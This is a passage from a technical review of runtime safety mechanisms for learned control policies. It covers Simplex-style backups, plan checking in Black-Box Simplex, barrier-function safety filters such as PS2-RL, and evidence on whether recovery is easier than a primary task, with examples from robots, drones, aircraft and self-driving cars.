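|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Backup with ordinary critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Backup with uncertainty-aware critic | 154 | 310 | 15 |

On the real robot, the better switch prevented about as many unsafe events as adding the backup had. A training run there lasted three hours, so 15 events is still one every 12 minutes. The critic also missed many dangers in unfamiliar conditions. In the usual setting for the USB task, it flagged 82% of the attempts that became unsafe, against 58% for the ordinary critic. With unfamiliar objects in view and the cables rearranged, it flagged 57% and the ordinary critic 51%. Most of its advantage in those conditions came from raising fewer false alarms, on 9% of safe attempts against 35% for the ordinary critic.

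*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a set rule rather than a learned switch to decide when the backup takes over. Its simulated walking robots hand over control whenever their height and tilt depart too far from those of a robot standing upright. The backup is a network trained only to stand and stay steady. The designers set the limits conservatively, so the backup takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen. During training, the three robots tested fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than with a standard learning algorithm that had no backup. These figures treat the backup as already available, so they exclude any falls in its own training.

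The same recipe produced backups of very different quality. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of the backup's interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simpler robot that moves only in a vertical plane. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that balancing in three dimensions is harder, and that they trained the Ant backup with a strong penalty on forceful movements, which limited how strongly it could correct.

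### Fewer violations and a guarantee

All these results are frequencies, measured with particular primaries on particular tasks. A Simplex guarantee holds for any primary, so engineers can retrain the primary without testing the backup again. A 73.1% reduction in failures may not carry over to a retrained primary, which may lead to different kinds of dangerous situations. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many failures remain. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, between 879 and 3,393 attempts per task still ended in failure over a million steps of training.

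Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work, and say that their method would have properties similar to those of proved designs if engineers knew the robot's dynamics and already had a set of states proved safe. Shithil and Liu say that their method does not guarantee zero violations. Daneshmand and colleagues say that safety cannot be guaranteed at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about how well the primary policy learns, but it assumes that the backup chooses a safe action with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem does not establish how large ε is, which is what someone who doubts the backup needs to know.

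A guarantee can be probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a system that learns a statistical model of its own dynamics, including how uncertain each prediction is. The primary may act only if the backup could then, with high probability, return the system to a base set within a fixed number of steps. Designers choose the risk they accept at each step, which determines the overall bound. For instance, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per step would allow up to about a 1% chance of violation over 1,000 steps. This bound depends on the statistical model and on the proof for the base set, so it would hold even if recovery were hard to learn.

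## The case that a backup need not be trusted if each of its plans is checked

A backup that fails in one recovery out of ten is dangerous mainly because nobody knows beforehand which one will fail. A separate program could identify the failures by simulating each recovery before the system depends on it. The system could then keep only the plans that work, and its safety would no longer depend on how often the backup is right. A defender who argues this way can accept that both networks are opaque, because a program that engineers can inspect checks each network's output before it reaches the controls.

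### How Black-Box Simplex works

Mehmood and colleagues turned this idea into a design they call the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, because it uses no knowledge of what is inside either policy. The backup in a classic Simplex system outputs one action at a time. Here it outputs a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the command the primary wants to carry out now and continues with a recovery. A component called the decision module takes the place of the switch and always holds one stored plan. Each control step runs as follows:

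1. The primary proposes a command for the current state.
2. The backup builds a plan that starts with that command.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check does not finish in time, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module removes that command from the plan. When only one command is left, the system repeats it indefinitely.
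5. The system reaches its next state, and the cycle starts again.

Every plan starts with the primary's command, so the primary is in control as long as the plans pass. When a plan fails, the system continues with the last plan that passed, and the next command in that plan begins a recovery. The primary regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

The car from the earlier examples shows the benefit of checking each plan. Travelling at 20 m/s with a proved braking backup, it had to brake 42 m from an obstacle, even if a learned backup could have steered round the obstacle from 20 m. Suppose the car is now 35 m away, and the learned backup offers a plan to hold speed for a tenth of a second, then steer onto the shoulder and stop. The decision module simulates the plan, finds no collision, and lets the car hold its speed. At 33 m, the backup mistakenly offers a plan that would clip the obstacle.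 The module rejects it, so the car follows the rest of the plan from 35 m, steering onto the shoulder and stopping. The car has come closer to the obstacle than the braking backup would have allowed, and the learned backup's mistake has led to an unplanned stop.

### The safety theorem

A plan is permanently safe from a given state if following it keeps the system in allowed states at every later step, under any disturbance the model includes. A decision module is correct if it accepts only permanently safe plans. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module is correct, the system stays safe no matter what the primary and the backup output.

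The proof is by induction. Let xᵢ be the state at step i and sᵢ the stored plan, and suppose that sᵢ is permanently safe from xᵢ. This holds at the start by assumption. The decision module either keeps sᵢ or replaces it with another plan that is permanently safe from xᵢ, since a correct module accepts no other kind. The system carries out the first command and reaches xᵢ₊₁, which must be an allowed state. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from xᵢ₊₁, because the definition covers every later step. The system therefore begins the next step with a permanently safe plan, and the same reasoning applies.

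The induction for the classic design required a backup that could recover from every state in its recoverable set, and engineers had to prove this in advance. The induction here requires only one working plan for the system's current state. That plan can come from a neural network, an optimiser or a random number generator, because the proof doesn't depend on how the plan was produced.

Each plan also has to end in a base set, as with any runtime check. A plan for a group of aircraft that cannot stop can end with them flying in circles that do not intersect.

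### What a bad backup costs

Safety alone is easy to achieve. A decision module that rejected every plan would count as correct, even though a car that started out parked would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the primary keeps control throughout under three conditions: the primary never proposes a command that would make recovery impossible, the backup finds a safe plan starting with the primary's command whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

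A poor backup breaks the second condition. It misses safe plans, so the system refuses harmless commands. If the backup outputs only nonsense, the system follows its starting plan forever. The backup's errors therefore reduce performance, which is much easier to test than safety. A designer can count unnecessary interruptions in a few hours of ordinary operation, whereas demonstrating a very low accident rate could take millions of representative demands.

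Mehmood and colleagues tried this with simulated robots that had to cross a circle to reach the opposite side. Both policies chose commands by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make the policies unreliable. In a test with twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. The minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

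### Fifteen aircraft and an imperfect neural backup

Their second study used a learned backup to keep simulated F-16s apart. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system stored its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and earlier researchers had trained the networks to approximate a reduced version of that table.

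There were good reasons to distrust this backup. The compression into networks had lost information, and most analysis of the system had considered only two aircraft. For larger groups, each aircraft ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest one. That advice assumed an aircraft starts turning at once, but an F-16 has to roll first. Researchers had proved some properties of the networks' individual outputs, but those proofs do not establish that aircraft following the outputs will stay apart.

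The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, all pointing at its centre and flying at 807 feet per second. The primary sent each one straight across, so without avoidance they would have met in the middle. The decision module accepted a plan only if no aircraft stalled or otherwise left the limits of the flight model, every pair kept the required separation, and the plan ended with all aircraft nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that are already moving apart will keep doing so if they fly straight at constant speed, so the result extends beyond the end of the simulation. Each aircraft could start with a plan to fly clockwise circles forever.

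The table gives the closest distance between any two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues required 1,500 ft, three times the horizontal distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Networks without the architecture | Networks with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed a near collision, and the check prevented it. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them unnecessarily far off course, keeping them more than 5,000 ft apart, whereas the checked system intervened only as much as the limit required. In the fifteen-aircraft case, which has 240 state variables, the aircraft flew in a pattern roughly like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

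These few symmetrical scenarios would be weak evidence that a backup is safe on its own. Here the safety argument rests on the theorem, and the scenarios mainly show that the system can get fifteen aircraft across the circle without permanently reverting to its starting plan. The separation of 1,500.5 ft also shows that the architecture will let aircraft come almost as close as the limit allows. Designers therefore have to include any margin for an inaccurate flight model in the limit itself, like the extra 1,000 ft here.

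### Shielding and barrier functions

In Black-Box Simplex, the system falls back on a fixed list of commands. When Mehmood and colleagues made the robots' positions and velocities uncertain, the range of places each robot might be grew over the course of the plan, because fixed commands cannot correct for errors.

Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding falls back on a policy instead. Before the system carries out the primary's action, a program simulates what would happen if a learned recovery policy took over right after it. If the recovery policy would reach the base set safely within a fixed number of steps, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the recovery policy takes control, and a simple controller that has been proved safe takes over from it inside the base set. The recovery policy chooses a new action at each step, so it can respond to small disturbances.

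Both methods either accept the primary's action or replace it, even when a small adjustment would be enough. A drone nearing a ceiling, for example, may only need to climb a little more slowly. Backup control barrier functions find such adjustments. Let B be a base set, inside which the backup hands over to a simple proved controller. With A the allowed states and φ(t; x) the backup's path from x, as before, the method uses the set

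C is the set of all states x for which φ(t; x) is in A at every time t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B.

C contains the states from which the backup reaches the base set within time T and stays safe on the way. It is a subset of the recoverable set, and a computer can test whether a state belongs to it by running one simulation, without a formula for C's boundary.

A system that starts in C and follows the backup stays in C. After time t, it still has a safe path that reaches the base set within the remaining T − t, and the simple controller keeps it there once it arrives. This is true of any backup, however poor, because C excludes states from which the backup fails, so a worse backup makes C smaller but no less safe.

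To keep the system in C, a program called a safety filter simulates the backup from the present state and calculates the clearance, such as the distance below a ceiling, at many points along the predicted path. It then chooses the action closest to the primary's proposal for which no clearance shrinks too fast. For instance, the rule might cap the rate of shrinking per second at four times the present clearance, which allows 2 m/s when 0.5 m is left, 0.4 m/s when 0.1 m is left, and zero when nothing is left. A similar rule keeps the end of the path in the base set. The filter always has at least one acceptable action, because following the backup keeps the system on the predicted path and leaves the predicted clearances unchanged.

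### PS2-RL

Engineers usually designed the backups for these filters by hand, often as simple linear controllers with small recoverable sets. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) say in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that the barrier function framework "shifts rather than eliminates the difficulty", because engineers no longer have to construct a large safe set but must design a good backup. The paper's method, PS2-RL, trains the backup instead.

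Only the base set needs a proof in advance. Near a resting point such as hovering, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) behaves almost linearly, so engineers can find a linear controller and an energy-like function that decreases whenever the drone is slightly off that point. The base set is the region where this function is below some value c. Engineers choose c small enough that the function decreases everywhere in the region except at the resting point, so the drone cannot leave. Every state in the region must also be allowed, and the controller's commands there must stay within the drone's limits. In the main quadrotor experiment, the drone hovers at 2 m under a 3 m ceiling, and the base set extends up to 2.49 m.

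Outside the base set, a neural network controls recovery. Its training score is βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely in N steps, and 0 if it leaves the allowed states or never arrives. For the quadrotor, β is 0.99 and a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a one-second recovery scores about 0.61 and a two-second recovery about 0.37. The network therefore learns to recover quickly, which matters because the filter counts only recoveries completed within two seconds. Training takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

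The researchers then freeze the backup and train the primary with the safety filter as its final layer. The filter adjusts every action before the drone carries it out, both during and after training. The learning algorithm can also calculate how a change in the primary's proposed action would change the adjusted action, so the primary learns to perform well within the filter's limits.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop while doing a complete flip, but the top of the loop was half a metre above the ceiling. They compared the learned backup with a hand-designed recovery controller on 3,584 sampled states, mostly along the route an unrestricted quadrotor would fly. The hand-designed controller recovered from 60% of them and the learned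 backup from 84%. For states within 25 cm of the ceiling, the hand-designed controller recovered from 35.5% and the learned backup from 69.3%. The sampled states were relevant to this task, and a backup trained around one loop may do worse elsewhere.

The backup fails from almost a third of the sampled states near the ceiling, which would be alarming if the system simply handed control to it there. With the filter, the drone never enters a state from which the simulation predicts that the backup would fail. Some of those states may be impossible for any backup to recover from.

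A second task used a simple model of a vehicle that had to follow a winding path while staying in its lane, although the path went outside the lane. On both tasks, the researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds and ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the share of the 10,000 episodes that had no violation, and the typical distance from the path, averaged over the middle half of the ten runs.

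| Method | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% | 0.53 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% | 0.97 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m | 97.8% | 0.68 m |
| No filter, large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 100% | 1.11 m |
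| No filter, small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 1.8% | 0.53 m |

The learned backup roughly halved the vehicle's distance from the path compared with the hand-designed one. It did not improve safety, since both versions of PS2-RL were completely safe. The vehicle controlled its speed less accurately with the learned backup, but speed counted for much less than position in the task. In a quadrotor test with two walls as well as the ceiling, PS2-RL again had no violations in 10,000 episodes, and its position error was 0.74 m.

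The violations under model predictive shielding show that a runtime check can fall short in practice. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between policies at the edge of the lane caused them. But switching cannot cause a violation if every check matches what the vehicle then does and every run starts from a recoverable state. At least one of those conditions must have failed in this implementation.

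### What happens without the filter

Yun and colleagues also flew the most accurate of their ten trained quadrotor policies for 1,000 episodes with the filter removed. The quadrotor went through the ceiling in every episode, by about half a metre on average, but never did so with the filter on. Adding the filter to a policy that had learned to fly the loop with no safety mechanism was also 100% safe. Training with the filter in place reduced tracking errors by 41% to 45% compared with adding it afterwards.

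The safety therefore comes from the filter and its backup, as the theorem predicts. The task's reward included no penalty for crossing the ceiling, and the filter always prevented it, so training did not teach the primary to stay below it. The guarantee does not cover a failure of the filter. If that happens, the primary will fly through the ceiling, whereas the policy trained with a large penalty stayed below it in 99.9% of episodes without a filter. Designers could presumably use both the filter and the penalty, with some loss of accuracy.

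Perfect safety in 10,000 simulated episodes also doesn't show that the filter's equations of motion describe a real drone, because the simulator uses the same equations. The test can still reveal programming errors. Yun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on hardware. They say the guarantee requires known dynamics without random disturbances, and they leave uncertain dynamics and limits based on camera images or other perception to future work.

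### Adding a learned backup or replacing a verified one

In PS2-RL, the learned backup replaces the hand-designed one everywhere outside the base set. In the vehicle task, this raised the share of states with a safe recovery from 22.7% to 32.6%. However, the learned backup failed from just under 1% of the states that the hand-designed controller could handle. The filter keeps the vehicle out of those states, so the loss affects performance rather than safety, but it could matter if the task required entering them.

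A designer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the old backups. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called RLBUS that adds a neural backup to several designed ones. At each step the system simulates all of them. A state counts as safe if at least one backup would reach a base set from it, so the safe set is the union of the sets belonging to the individual backups:

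C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C(learned)

Adding a set to a union cannot make the union smaller. But the method uses a smooth approximation that lies slightly inside the true union, so adding a useless backup can shrink the approximation a little. The guarantee holds no matter how badly the neural backup performs.

This also lets a system train its backup while it operates. At first the neural backup may recover from hardly any states, so the system stays where the designed backups can save it. As the network improves, the safe set grows, and the system can explore further and collect data there. PS2-RL has only its base set to start from, and it trains its backup in simulation, where a failed recovery does no harm.

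Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated inverted pendulum with two designed backups, one that holds the pendulum upright and one that holds it horizontal. The task rewarded an angle of about 46 degrees from upright, which neither designed backup could cover. With no safety mechanism, the primary violated the limits several times during training. With only the designed backups, it never violated them, but the pendulum could not reach the best angle. With the neural backup added, there were still no violations, and after 100 episodes of training the safe set had grown to include that angle. This is a small test, since a pendulum has only two state variables, and simulating every backup at every step would take more computation on a larger system.

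Adding a learned backup to verified ones is safe here only because the system also checks the learned one. Without that check, the system would lose its guarantee as soon as it left the recoverable sets of the verified backups.

### What is still trusted

If each plan is checked, neither the learned backup nor the primary has to be trusted. The guarantee still depends on the dynamics model, the checker, the base set, the starting plan and enough time to compute. The classic Simplex design depends on most of these too, but it does more of the work before operation begins.

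The check tests each plan only in the model, so its results depend on the model's accuracy. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this an unreasonable burden, because a proof made in advance also needs an accurate model. That comparison is fair for a verified backup, but a designer who previously relied on testing a learned backup on the real machine takes on a new assumption. The model also has to start from the correct state, so the sensors must still be trusted. If the backup learned its recoveries in the same inaccurate simulation that the checker uses, the checker will not catch the resulting mistakes.

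The checker must never accept an unsafe plan. It can be an ordinary program that engineers test and inspect, but its task is harder than replaying a simulation. The PS2-RL filter examines the quadrotor's path at 101 moments over two seconds, so its designers also need a limit on how much can change between those moments. When the model includes disturbances, the checker must cover every state they could produce. For seven robots with simple linear dynamics, Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds. They say the same calculation is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, and in the F-16 study they simulated a single predicted path.

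The argument for the base set can contain errors. In the robot study, the decision module accepts a plan if every pair of robots keeps its distance throughout and, at the end, the straight paths ahead of them do not cross. This condition is slightly too weak, because two robots approaching each other on parallel tracks one unit apart would pass closer than the limit of 1.7 even though their paths never cross. The mistake apparently did no harm in the experiments, where the backup drove the robots outwards, but the safety theorem does not apply to a module with this flaw. The F-16 study used a sounder condition, requiring the aircraft to be already moving apart. For PS2-RL, the theorem shows that a small enough base set exists, but engineers still have to establish that theirs is small enough.

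The system also needs a safe plan before it takes its first action. The robots started at rest, and the aircraft could begin by circling. Yun and colleagues accepted a starting state only if a simulation showed that the backup could recover from it. A system may have no such plan if it is switched on during an emergency or pushed off course by a gust stronger than the model allows. The theorem then gives no guarantee, and the outcome depends on how good the unverified backup is.

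Running out of time is less serious in Black-Box Simplex, because the system follows its stored plan whenever a check is late. The timer and the stored plan still have to work, and frequent delays would keep the primary from controlling the system. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, simulating fifteen aircraft one after another covers about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. Real use would probably require faster or parallel computation. PS2-RL is much closer to real-time operation, taking 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds available for each quadrotor decision. However, Yun and colleagues measured this on a data-centre graphics processor, which a small drone could not carry.

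## Is recovering from danger a simpler task?

Engineers often have no model good enough to check a backup policy's plans. In those cases, the argument for a learned backup rests on the claim that recovery is easier than the primary policy's job. Whether recovery is easier depends largely on how close the system is to a safe resting state, where it can stay indefinitely without harm and with hardly any control.

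A slow warehouse robot is almost always close to a safe state. Its backup can cut power to the wheels, and the robot halts within a few centimetres. This backup doesn't have to be learned, and neither does the backup for a language-model agent that can refuse a request. An aircraft in flight can't stop, because it stalls if it flies too slowly. It can circle in clear air, but only while its controls work and it has fuel. A legged robot in the middle of a jump has even fewer options. It will touch down within a fraction of a second, and until then it can only position its body and legs for the landing.

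Cars fall between these cases. When a self-driving car cannot continue safely, it slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the remaining risk may still exceed the level that people accept as safe. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, give the examples of a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing.

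*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the path of an ambulance crew heading to a fatal shooting. News reports and hearings like these show that a stationary car can do harm without touching anything, though not how often this happens.

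Stopping to ask a human for help can also fail when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker for confirmation. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests spiked, replies came late, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on.

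The danger may not be over even after a successful stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes cases in which a human operator must either leave the car in an unacceptable place or move it at an unacceptable risk. It suggests letting the car drive only where a stop would be acceptable. That keeps recovery simple but rules out some places the car could otherwise drive.

### Three objectives for a backup

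Penalising failure, as Recovery RL does, is the obvious way to train a backup, but a system can avoid failure for a long time without getting any safer. For example, an aircraft can avoid collisions by circling until it runs out of fuel, and it would receive no penalty in a training simulation that leaves out fuel.

Researchers therefore distinguish several objectives. Let F be the set of failure states and T a set of target states, such as those in which a car is parked on the shoulder.

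- Avoid: the system never enters F.
- Reach-avoid: the system enters T at some time τ, and does not enter F at any time up to τ.
- Reach-avoid-stay: the system never enters F, and from some time τ onwards it remains in T.

A policy that achieves reach-avoid-stay also achieves the other two, so reach-avoid-stay can't be easier than either. Reach-avoid doesn't specify what happens after arrival, which is harmless if staying is easy, as it is for a parked car. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an emergency manoeuvre essentially as a reach-avoid task, in which the vehicle must reach a set of minimal-risk states in finite time without breaking a safety limit on the way. It also warns that the manoeuvre might cause a collision if other road users don't behave as expected.

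With a proved base set, a learned backup only has to arrive. Without one, it has to learn to stay as well.

### The gap-jumping robot

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, tested what happens when a safety mechanism learns each of these objectives. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables, had to jump across a 25 cm gap. It failed if its body came too close to the ground, tilted too far or hit something with any part except its feet. The target was to be upright and near the ground on the far side.

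The primary policy only walked towards the far side. A learned safety filter adjusted its actions to keep the objective achievable. In simulation, a second network pushed the robot's body with forces of up to 30 newtons, chosen to do the most harm.

For the third objective, Oh and colleagues used a strict version of reach-avoid-stay, in which the robot must remain in the target from the moment it first arrives. They trained this filter in two stages. First, a network learned to estimate the largest safety margin that the robot could keep forever on the far side, despite the worst pushes. The robot can stay safe from any state where this margin is at least zero. A second network then learned to reach those states, treating any other arrival on the far side as a failure, including a landing too unsteady to hold.

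The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated attempts with each filter.

| Objective | Stayed safe | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The avoid filter almost never got the robot across the gap, because staying on the near side does not count as failure and nothing in the objective favours building up the speed for a jump. In one example, the robot ended with its front legs on the far side and its hind legs on the near side.

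The reach-avoid filter got the robot across, but its task ended on arrival, so it did not favor landings that the robot could hold. More than a quarter of the crossings with this filter ended in failure, compared with only about 3% with the strict filter.

The avoid and strict filters were about equally safe, since the difference between 85.6% and 86.9% is not statistically significant. Avoiding failure was a reasonable safety objective while the robot had solid ground under it, but it is inadequate when the robot can't stay where it is, for instance because it has already jumped.

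The same pattern appeared in simulated races between small-scale cars, with 1,000 races per filter. The target was to be ahead of an opponent. The avoid filter completed 98.2% of races without a collision but overtook only once per race on average, because it stayed behind slower cars. The reach-avoid filter averaged 3.6 overtakes, but only 56.8% of its races were free of collisions. The strict filter averaged 9.6 overtakes and had no collision in 98.0% of races.

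The jumping experiment counts against the claim that recovery is the simpler task, because the primary only had to walk and the filter had to make the robot jump. But this filter did more than a backup normally would, since it had to complete the mission. If the primary could already jump, a backup might only have to land the robot safely. Even that may be hard, since about 13% of attempts failed with the best filter, although under deliberately harmful pushes. Oh and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantees do not automatically extend to learned networks.

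### How well simple fallbacks work in traffic

Experiments with cars make recovery look simpler. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate 300 hours of human driving and added a fallback that involved no learning. The fallback checks each path the network plans against the car's physical limits, the traffic rules and the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the fallback generates alternatives that follow the lane while holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It then selects the acceptable one closest to the network's plan.

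In simulation, the fallback cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Collisions were also rare when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and drove badly by itself. A short set of rules could therefore handle most of the dangers that the network created. But the fallback also increased passive behaviour by 29.5%, counted when the car was much slower than the human driver had been and had fallen behind. In more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the fallback controlled the car about 7.9% of the time.

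The simulation probably made stopping look safer than it is. The other cars adjusted their speed to avoid collisions, so a car behind would normally brake in time, whereas a real driver might not. The fallback also could not handle some dangers. In one case, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance.

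Hand-written driving rules have remained competitive in the five years since SafetyNet. In *Mosaic* (2026), the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores about 92 on nuPlan, a standard driving benchmark, while the learned Diffusion Planner scores between 82 and 90. On interPlan, which contains rarer situations, PDM-Closed scores 41 and Diffusion Planner 25. *RAD-LAD* (2026) also reports that many learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed for reliability, though PDM-Closed's fixed design limits it in unusual situations. These scores measure driving in general, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery.

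The ranking can reverse when a collision is close. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tested planners in scenarios where other vehicles cause danger. Rule-based planners scored low because the scenarios fell outside their rules. A network trained partly on collision data scored 46.6% higher overall than PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. A learned planner without similar training data still crashed, so the advantage came from the collision data as well as from learning.

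*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares simple and more elaborate recoveries on simulated routes with unusual hazards, using the same learned planner for both. In the simple version, a conservative fallback takes over when a checking program rejects the planner's path. In the elaborate version, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, selects a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The checking program tests the proposed path, and the model can revise a path that fails.

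| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checks and conservative fallback | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With checks and richer recovery | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The richer recovery completed more routes but had almost three times as many collisions as the conservative fallback. Moving past an obstacle creates risks that waiting behind it does not. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Its safety layer scores possible paths partly by the progress they make. When the researchers removed the progress term, the car had fewer collisions, even per kilometre, but moved forward much less.

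Collisions were therefore easiest to avoid when the car did not also have to make progress. But collision counts leave out some of the harm from stopping, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the car.

### When the fallback has to be a full driver

Hanselaar and colleagues argue that a situation too difficult for the primary system may also be too difficult for a simple fallback. They propose running two or more complete driving systems in parallel. Each perceives the surroundings and plans independently, and each could finish the journey. When one system's plan looks dangerous, an arbiter switches to another system that has a safe plan. If none does, the vehicle performs a simple emergency manoeuvre.

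In this design, the main backup has the same task as the primary. It can be useful because it makes different mistakes, but the argument that its task is simpler no longer applies.

The simulations support only part of the argument. Hanselaar and colleagues gave the primary various faults, such as failing to see a pedestrian, at speeds between 29 and 90 km/h. When only the primary had the fault, a design with a simple braking fallback had no collisions, but it never continued the journey. The Safety Shell also had no collisions, and it always continued. The extra driving system therefore improved availability (the car's ability to carry on) but could not reduce collisions, because the simple fallback already prevented them all.

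The simple fallback, which only braked, had more crashes than the two-system Safety Shell when the second system detected an obstacle about a second or less before impact, because the Safety Shell could brake and steer at the same time. This is the study's best support for the claim that hard situations need a more capable backup. The tests did not account for the danger of standing still in fast traffic, where the argument against simple fallbacks seems strongest.

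### Where a learned backup adds most

These results are a problem for anyone who defends learned backups by saying that recovery is simple. When recovery is simple, engineers can write a fallback by hand and perhaps prove it safe. They want a learned backup for the situations a simple one can't handle, which are the ones where recovery is hardest. SafetyNet's result shows how much a few rules can do, but also how often a learned backup would be unnecessary.

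An overall success rate can hide this. Suppose a car meets 1,000 emergencies and a braking backup handles 900 of them. A learned backup handles 890 of the same 900 and 60 of the remaining 100. Its overall success rate is 95%, compared with 90% for braking. But it succeeds in only 60% of the emergencies that braking fails to handle, which are the reason for having a learned backup. The designer should report the two groups separately, because the 890 easy successes are weak evidence of how the network will do in the other 100. Even PS2-RL's learned backup, which did far better near the ceiling than the hand-designed one, often failed there.

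Recovery has to be simpler than the primary's task, but it doesn't have to be simpler than braking. Steering round an obstacle and stopping on the shoulder is harder than an emergency stop, but it doesn't require the car to find its way across a city, merge into heavy traffic or give passengers a comfortable ride. A network might learn the manoeuvre well with far less training than a complete driver needs.

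This answer is plausible for cars but will not hold for every system. An airliner that has lost its engines still has to land, which is harder without power. For a robot in mid-jump, landing safely may be the hardest part of the primary policy's task.

Engineers could compare the difficulty of the two tasks by training two networks of the same size with the same learning algorithm and simulator. One would learn the primary's whole task, and the other would learn to recover from states in which the simple backup fails. The engineers would then plot each network's failure rate against the amount of training, counting any attempt that broke a safety limit or did not reach its goal as a failure. If the recovery network reached a 5% failure rate after one million steps and the primary network after 20 million, recovery would be simpler by this measure.

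The test should exclude states from which no policy could recover, such as the speeding car two feet from a wall. Otherwise, physically unavoidable failures would be mistaken for evidence that recovery is hard to learn. For a simulated system, engineers could identify many of these states by running a slow, thorough search for any sequence of actions that leads to recovery. A failed search would not prove that recovery is impossible, so they should separately report the states where this remains uncertain.

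A simpler measure of difficulty is how well a policy with no skill performs. In the tests of *AutoAgent0*, choosing a manoeuvre at random led to a successful recovery 52.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the full method. So about half of the recovery attempts required little skill in choosing, while even the full method failed in about a third. The comparison is approximate because each version drove differently and got into different emergencies. Random choice also led to 0.210 collisions per route, about four times as many as the conservative fallback, so a high rate of successful recoveries does not make a method safe.

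Even if recovery takes less training than the primary policy's task, the backup can still fail too often to make the system safer.

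## Does the backup meet a narrower range of situations, or harder ones?

Designers can train a backup mainly on the few kinds of situation in which it has to act. But the primary's mistakes determine which situations those are, and whatever caused those mistakes may also affect the backup.

### Where demands come from

The primary policy's errors determine where the system gets into danger, and therefore which states are most common in the activation distribution. If a car's primary policy handles most traffic well but often fails to detect motorcycles at dusk, many of the backup's activations will involve motorcycles at dusk, even though they are a small part of ordinary driving. The switch's threshold determines how close the danger is when the backup takes over.

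The car with the braking backup shows how narrow the resulting distribution can be. At 20 m/s, with a threshold of 42 m and 2 m of travel between checks, the backup takes over when the obstacle is 40 to 42 m away, unless the obstacle appears suddenly. If engineers trained a backup for this car from distances spread evenly between 0 and 200 m, only 1% of the training states at this speed would fall in the 2 m range where nearly all the takeovers would happen.

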